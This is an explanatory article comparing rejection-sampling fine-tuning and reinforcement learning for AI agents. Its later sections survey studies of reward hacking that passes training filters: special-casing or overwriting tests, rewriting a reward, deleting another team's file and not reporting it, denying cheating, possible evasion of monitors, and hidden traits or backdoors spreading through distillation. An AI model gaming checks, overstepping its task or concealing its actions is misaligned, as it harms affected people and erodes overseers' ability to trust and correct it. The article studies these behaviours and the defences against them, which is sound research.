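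Reinforcement learning can also come before RFT, to produce a better generator for it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Its training starts with a small set of written-out reasoning examples, followed by GRPO with 16 answers per question. The resulting model answers each question in a large pool four times. An answer enters the RFT set if it is correct and its reasoning passes a check by a language-model critic. The selection favours questions where the four attempts agree. About a million examples remain.

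Tencent's team goes back to the checkpoint from before the reasoning training instead of continuing to train the model that wrote those answers. It fine-tunes that checkpoint on the million examples, together with questions answered directly. The team says reinforcement learning leaves a model with a narrow range of behaviour, which further training would carry over. Starting from the earlier checkpoint keeps the reasoning that passed the filter and drops the rest.

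A second stage of reinforcement learning follows, in which the team trains two copies of the new model separately and then merges their parameters. One copy trains on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and the other on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. The finished model ranked first among models of similar size on 19 of 38 benchmarks. That result reflects the whole process, including new data and a new architecture, so we can't tell from it how much the RFT stage contributed. Also, most of the training examples are single answers rather than long runs.

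### The case for staying offline

Reinforcement learning is expensive when every rollout uses paid services. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter search agent cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the provider's limits. The project therefore trained its agent with RFT on 33,000 filtered runs from proprietary models, followed by DPO, and used no live reinforcement learning.

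The team built the pairs by having the RFT model attempt each task several times and a language model score the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred attempt scored higher. Training on about 21,000 pairs raised the score on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points and 2.2 on average. The final agent scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with reinforcement learning.

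Other results in the OffSeeker paper weaken its argument that online training is unnecessary. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH. Reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on that test, and by an average of 10.4 points over four benchmarks. It lowered DeepDive-9B's BrowseComp-ZH score from 15.7 to 15.1. The benefit of online training varies widely between projects, and OffSeeker's two-point gain from DPO is at the low end of that range.

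The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the paper puts the search cost of its offline training at zero, leaving out the searches needed to collect the runs. Its cost estimates for other projects assume 15 searches per task at $1 per thousand searches. At that rate, the 33,000 accepted runs alone would have cost about $500, more than the 50 steps of GRPO. The main advantage of offline data is that others can reuse it. The project published its runs and pairs, so other teams can train on them without paying for searches.

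### Conditions that favour each method

An agent that never succeeds needs a teacher's runs to learn from. If it succeeds on a few percent of tasks, RFT is the natural first step, especially when the failures come from bad formatting or an unfamiliar routine. Once it succeeds often, failures become scarcer and more informative than successes, so methods that use them become more useful. The small gain from RFT on WebShop and the large gain from reinforcement learning after RFT on software tasks both fit this pattern.

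The cost of a rollout can matter more than the choice of algorithm. At 4,096 answers per iteration, 100 iterations of the maths experiment use about 410,000 samples. That many coding runs would cost about $410,000 at SWE-Gym's 2024 figure of $1 per attempt. SWE-Gym collected only about 6,000 runs in total. RFT and DPO can make several passes over a batch of expensive runs. GRPO gains less from each repeat because clipping stops its updates once the policy has moved too far.

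Live exploration is also risky. Agent Q's search tries many actions on a real site and needs to go back when one fails, but an agent can't undo a payment or a sent email. Putta and colleagues warn that such mistakes limit where developers can safely use the method. RFT on a teacher's runs or on supervised recordings keeps a half-trained agent from experimenting on real accounts. A realistic simulation, such as a disposable copy of a code project, removes most of this risk and makes reinforcement learning more practical.

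A single final reward is less informative on long tasks, whichever method uses it. Adding step-level comparisons to whole-run DPO gained 9.9 points on OpenTable but only 0.9 on the shorter WebShop tasks. Reinforcement learning with a final reward can still work on long tasks, though. It nearly doubled the software agents' success rate after RFT, even though they worked for dozens of steps with little guidance beyond a test result at the end and a penalty for taking too long.

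## What unwanted behaviour can pass the filter?

There are three ways an accepted run can teach an agent something its developers didn't want. The filter may have counted a cheat as a success. The agent may have reached its result honestly but considered cheating at length in its reasoning. Or the run may look ordinary to every reader but still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. A stricter check on results can catch the cheats, but not the reasoning about cheating or the hidden trait.

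### Cheats that count as successes

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that sorts dates, and it can see the three tests that will check its work. It can repair the function or add three lines that return the expected answers for only those three inputs. Adding the lines is reward hacking, because it earns a good score in a way the task's designer didn't intend. Both patches pass the tests, so RFT raises the probability of every action in both runs, including the step in which the agent copied the expected answers into the code.

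Suppose the agent repairs the function honestly in 20% of its runs, cheats successfully in 5% and fails in the other 75%. Cheats then make up 20% of the accepted runs, so a policy that imitated those runs perfectly would cheat four times as often as before. As with other false positives, the risk is greatest on hard tasks, where honest successes are rare.

An ordinary wrong patch usually concerns one bug, but a cheating strategy can work on many tasks. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) used expert iteration with deliberately flawed rewards to test whether a model that learns to cheat on some tasks also cheats more on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one went into the training set. Each of the 15 rounds used 100 prompts from each of four datasets, which rewarded behaviour such as telling users what they already believed.

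The researchers then tested the model on four datasets it had not trained on, where it hacked 2.6 times as often as before. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, on a task that offered a choice between a sound program and one that only special-cased the tests. It was only one point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct. In its private reasoning, the model also more often considered what the user or grader believed and how someone would evaluate the answer. Such reasoning helps a model exploit almost any flawed task, which may be why the hacking spread. However, the tasks were simple multiple-choice questions, and the model is now old.

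McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, trained GPT-4o-mini on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. The model first earned rewards for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, then for overrating bad poems, and then for marking an unfinished checklist as complete. After each of these tasks, the team kept the attempts that reached a reward threshold and fine-tuned the latest model on them. In a final task, used only for testing, the model could rewrite the code that computed its reward.

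The team collected these attempts in two ways. In the standard version, the model got one try. In the other, it saw its reward after a failed try, reflected on how to do better, and tried again, for up to five tries in all. Only the successful attempt entered the training set. Reflection made rare cheats much easier to find. On one checklist task, the untrained model never cheated in about 10,000 single tries, but it cheated in 2% of the sequences with reflection.

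Models trained with reflection rewrote their own reward in two of three repetitions, though very rarely, and models trained without it never did. The comparison is weakened because training stopped whenever a task produced fewer than ten accepted attempts, so only one repetition without reflection got through all the training tasks, compared with two with reflection. The result still matters for agent projects that give feedback and allow retries when they collect data, as daVinci-Agency does, because retries can let a model find cheats it would almost never find in a single attempt.

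In both experiments, the rewards favoured cheating on every training task. In a normal training set, cheating trajectories would be a minority, and neither experiment shows how small that minority must be to be harmless.

Even harmless cheats can have wider effects. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on 1,073 short dialogues, written by GPT-4o, in which an assistant produces poor work that games a stated measure, such as a few unit tests or a count of polite phrases. The researchers had removed dialogues with harmful content, such as lies or dangerous advice. The trained models gamed new measures too, and the paper reports that some also became misaligned more broadly.

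### How often today's models cheat

The share of cheats in a training set depends partly on the model that produces the runs. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that developers could use to choose that model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

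Not all of these cheats involve tests. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A filter that checked only the free space would accept that run.

For RFT, the share of cheats among passing runs is more useful than the share among all runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports this share for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so 37.1% of the passes were cheats. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. If developers kept every passing run, more than a third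 of their training examples would show cheating.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found cheating in 0.3% of its records for the benchmark Cybench, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different detection methods, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects more cheating. NIST warns that its tool may have missed cases. It also lists SWE-bench Verified among the benchmarks where agents have solved tasks with information they weren't meant to have. SWE-Prime addresses this kind of cheating with a scoring rule against looking up the answer in a project's version history.

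The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its definition covers any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates between 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

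Cheating also spreads between agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". These agents learned from text in their context and received no training, but the finding is relevant to developers who put earlier attempts into the prompt as examples when collecting runs. They need to remove the cheats first, because labelling them isn't enough.

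### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

In the experiments described so far, the training data contained cheats. In an August 2025 experiment, researchers removed every cheat they could find from the training set, but training on it still raised the model's rate of cheating.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one test expected 20 as the smallest of the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass such a test is to special-case it, so an honest solution fails. The procedure was as follows:

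1. Generate answers under a prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case them. Under this prompt, 28% of answers were hacks.
2. Sample ten answers per problem and select honest ones. Remove any remaining hacks with a model judge, then check by hand.
3. Delete the sentence that encouraged hacking from the prompt.
4. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, with their reasoning.

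The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers skipped step 3 and left the encouragement in the prompt, training on honest answers reduced hacking. The answers in both training sets met the same standard of honesty, so the difference came from the changed prompt.

The reasoning in the training examples may explain the hacks on new problems. Half of the accepted answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Some considered a workaround before settling on the correct code. This reasoning was a response to the encouragement in the prompt. When that encouragement is removed, the model learns to reason about passing the tests without being asked, and some of that reasoning leads to a hack on new problems.

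RFT can create the same mismatch when developers collect runs with one prompt and train with another, as STaR does with its hints. A team might also add a line such as "make sure all tests pass" to get more successful runs, then leave it out of the training set because users won't write it.

The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But every model hacked more after training with the changed prompt than after training with the original one. The most natural reading is that the reasoning in the examples encourages hacking while the answers discourage it, and that the answers matter more for a model that already hacks often.

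### How strong is that result?

Critics questioned whether the data were free of hacks, since a language model judge had done most of the checking. The researchers replied that they had read many of the 146 examples themselves, searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. These replies answer the objection well, and the researchers published the data so that others could check them.

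Another suggestion was that the filter had biased the sample. If it removed the problems most prone to hacking, a model could get no closer to hacking on the remaining ones than talking about it, and training would reward that talk. The researchers pointed out that with ten samples per problem, they could often keep an honest answer even where hacks were common. That reduces the bias but doesn't rule it out, because honest answers to such problems may still differ from typical ones.

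Some readers didn't find the result surprising, because taking answers written under a special prompt and training a model on them without that prompt is a known way to make the prompted behaviour permanent. The new finding is that the model learned the behaviour even though every answer that displayed it had been removed.

A fourth objection was to the claim that training on honest answers with the changed prompt caused nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks. The all-hacks training kept the encouraging prompt, so that model could have learned to follow instructions rather than to hack unprompted. The objection is sound, and the comparison makes the effect look larger than it is. But the objection doesn't affect the main comparison, which is between training on honest answers with and without the changed prompt.

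The experiment also doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the effect. Several readers suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed this would be a valuable test. In a random sample of ten examples, only two had clearly suspicious reasoning and one was borderline, so the harmful signal may come from a minority of examples or from something less visible. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why current commercial models hack.

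The same researchers later reduced hacking by reversing the procedure. They generated answers with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers with a prompt that permitted it. The model learned to behave well even when the prompt permitted misbehaviour, and it gamed flawed rewards less often. If this works for agents, developers could collect runs with strict instructions against cheating, then relax those instructions in the training examples.

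### Traits that no reader can see

A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter keeps only the outputs that consist entirely of three-digit numbers in the right format. A student model trained on these outputs then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

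Here is a short calculation that suggests why this happens when teacher and student share a starting point. Let the student begin at parameters θ₀, and let the teacher be a slightly changed copy at θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε its small size. Write $q_0$ for the distribution of the original model's accepted runs and $q_T$ for the teacher's. To first order in ε, the average gradient that the student follows is

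$$\mathbb{E}_{q_T}[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(\tau)] \approx \mathbb{E}_{q_0}[\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(\tau)] + \varepsilon\, C\Delta$$

The first term on the right is the push that the student would get from its own accepted runs. In the second, C is the covariance matrix of the gradients, which describes how they vary between accepted runs. The overlap of that term with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top} C \Delta = \mathrm{Var}_{q_0}\big(\Delta^{\top}\nabla\log P_{\theta_0}(\tau)\big) \ge 0$$

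A variance can't be negative, so whatever the runs are about, the extra term never points away from the teacher's change and usually points partly towards it. Filtering changes which runs count in the variance but can't make it negative. The calculation covers only small changes and the first training step, and it doesn't show that the effect is strong enough to matter or that the trait will appear. In the cat experiment, the teacher's trait came from a prompt rather than from changed parameters, so the formula applies only by analogy.

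If the student has a different base model, Δ no longer describes a change to it, and the argument fails. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this with two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. When Qwen trained on number lists from OLMo teachers, its preference for the teacher's animal was no higher than before:

| Teacher's favourite | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
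|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |

Transfer is also fragile between copies of the same model. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves and a rank of 32, the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, it was 12.9%. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers updated all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread.

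Other results from 2026 suggest that this kind of transfer is still a risk for agents. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred in all eight new kinds of task it tried, although the strength varied greatly. In the summarisation task, for example, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while one for giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transfer of more complex traits, including a tendency to hack in an agentic environment and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). It also found that the effect was sensitive to the exact setup, and describes its results as proof that such transfer can occur, not as a measure of how often it occurs in normal training.

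Ordinary self-training carries little of this risk, because a policy that learns from its own runs already has any traits they could pass on. The risk arises when the model that generates the runs has changed since it split from the student. This happens in ReST-EM and Tencent's robot project, which both restart the student from an earlier checkpoint. Subliminal learning could then bring back some of the changes the restart was meant to discard, though nobody has tested this on either project.

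### What the defences achieve

When a monitor flags a run as cheating, developers can discard the run or penalise it, but RFT only allows discarding. A December 2025 experiment compared the two options, using reinforcement learning with GRPO rather than RFT.

In that experiment, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could earn the reward by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the function in only 0.09% of answers. It discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, 79% of its answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct but still overwrote the function.

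The researchers then added monitors of different quality and repeated each setup three times:

| Monitor | Flagged answers discarded | Flagged answers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.9% hacks | About 0% hacks |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | One of three repetitions learned to hack | 0% hacks |
| Language model as judge | Two of three repetitions learned to hack | No repetition above 20% hacks |

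With a perfect monitor, discarding cheats and penalising them both nearly eliminated hacking, and each produced a model that programmed better than one trained in an environment without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, discarding worked less well than penalising. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four repetitions with discarding and one with penalties. Those numbers are too small to settle the comparison, but theory suggests the same ranking, since discarding a cheat gives the model no reason to avoid it.

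Hacking rose slightly even when a perfect monitor discarded every successful hack. Correct answers that also overwrote the test function stayed in the training data because they weren't successful hacks, and overwriting became more common. Developers can avoid this by rejecting any run in which the model tries to cheat, even if its final answer is right.

Penalties can also fail if they are too small. In one experiment, an answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and a correct one earned 3 more. The penalty cancelled those 3 points when the monitor caught a hack. A monitor with 90% accuracy would miss one hack in ten, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure in the right format. In one repetition, the model started hacking for this reason.

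Monitors became less accurate as training went on, losing about 16 points in repetitions where the model learned to hack. In one of these, the answers grew far longer than usual, and the judge was worst at long answers. This might be evasion, but the researchers had too few repetitions to be sure. Within one round of RFT, the model can't adapt to the monitor because all the runs exist before training starts. Repeated rounds bring back some of the pressure to evade the monitor.

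Monitoring what a model writes about its own conduct also has limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in AISI's tests didn't admit to cheating when asked. According to 茄子, reading the models' reasoning also failed to reveal every case. A filter that rejects runs with suspicious reasoning still keeps cheating runs that don't mention the cheating, so the student may learn to cheat silently. Checks on what the agent did, such as which files it opened or changed, don't have this problem.

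Instructions can reduce cheating before any filter is applied. In Kouremetis's tests, models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and set automatic failure as the penalty. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the warnings increased cheating. Cheating also shifted from web searches, which are easy to spot, towards probing the testing system.

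Inoculation prompting uses a different kind of prompt, which permits hacking during training and is removed afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the permission instead of learning it as a general habit. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the technique gave only modest protection, and results varied widely between repetitions. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming skill the most. Earlier work found the technique effective in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to RFT, but the benefit there also depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

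### Reading the data before training

With RFT, developers have the complete training set before they change the model. In reinforcement learning, a run can influence the model minutes after it finishes, so a monitor has to be fast and cheap. Because of limits on cost and time, the Qwen3-4B experiment used a small judge that gave one verdict per answer, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training. Developers with a fixed dataset can use a slower judge, rerun every patch against hidden tests, and recheck all the runs when they learn of a new cheat.

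People can also read a sample. If a random sample of 300 runs contains no cheats, developers can be 95% confident that cheats make up less than about 1% of the set, since

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

In a training set the size of *Marathoner*'s, a 1% share of cheats would still be about 400 runs. Ruling out a share above 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 runs, and reading even 300 long ones is a lot of work. The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every cheat they see, but an agent that looks up a published solution and retypes it in its own style may leave only one suspicious line in a record of 200,000 tokens.

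Inspection is most useful against cheating, because cheating leaves traces in the agent's actions. It can also help with suspect reasoning if developers know what to look for. In the August 2025 experiment, a search for mentions of passing tests would have flagged about a third of the examples, even though every answer was honest. A simpler precaution is to compare the prompts used to collect trajectories with those used in training, and to look closely at any instruction that appears in only one set.

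Reading the data does almost nothing to prevent subliminal learning, since lists of three-digit numbers were enough to carry a trait. Choosing a teacher with a different base model removes the best-documented form of the risk. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also presents a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without harming task performance. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that passed between different models and survived data filtering. Developers therefore also need to test the trained agent on tasks that offer a chance to cheat, and compare it with the model they started from.
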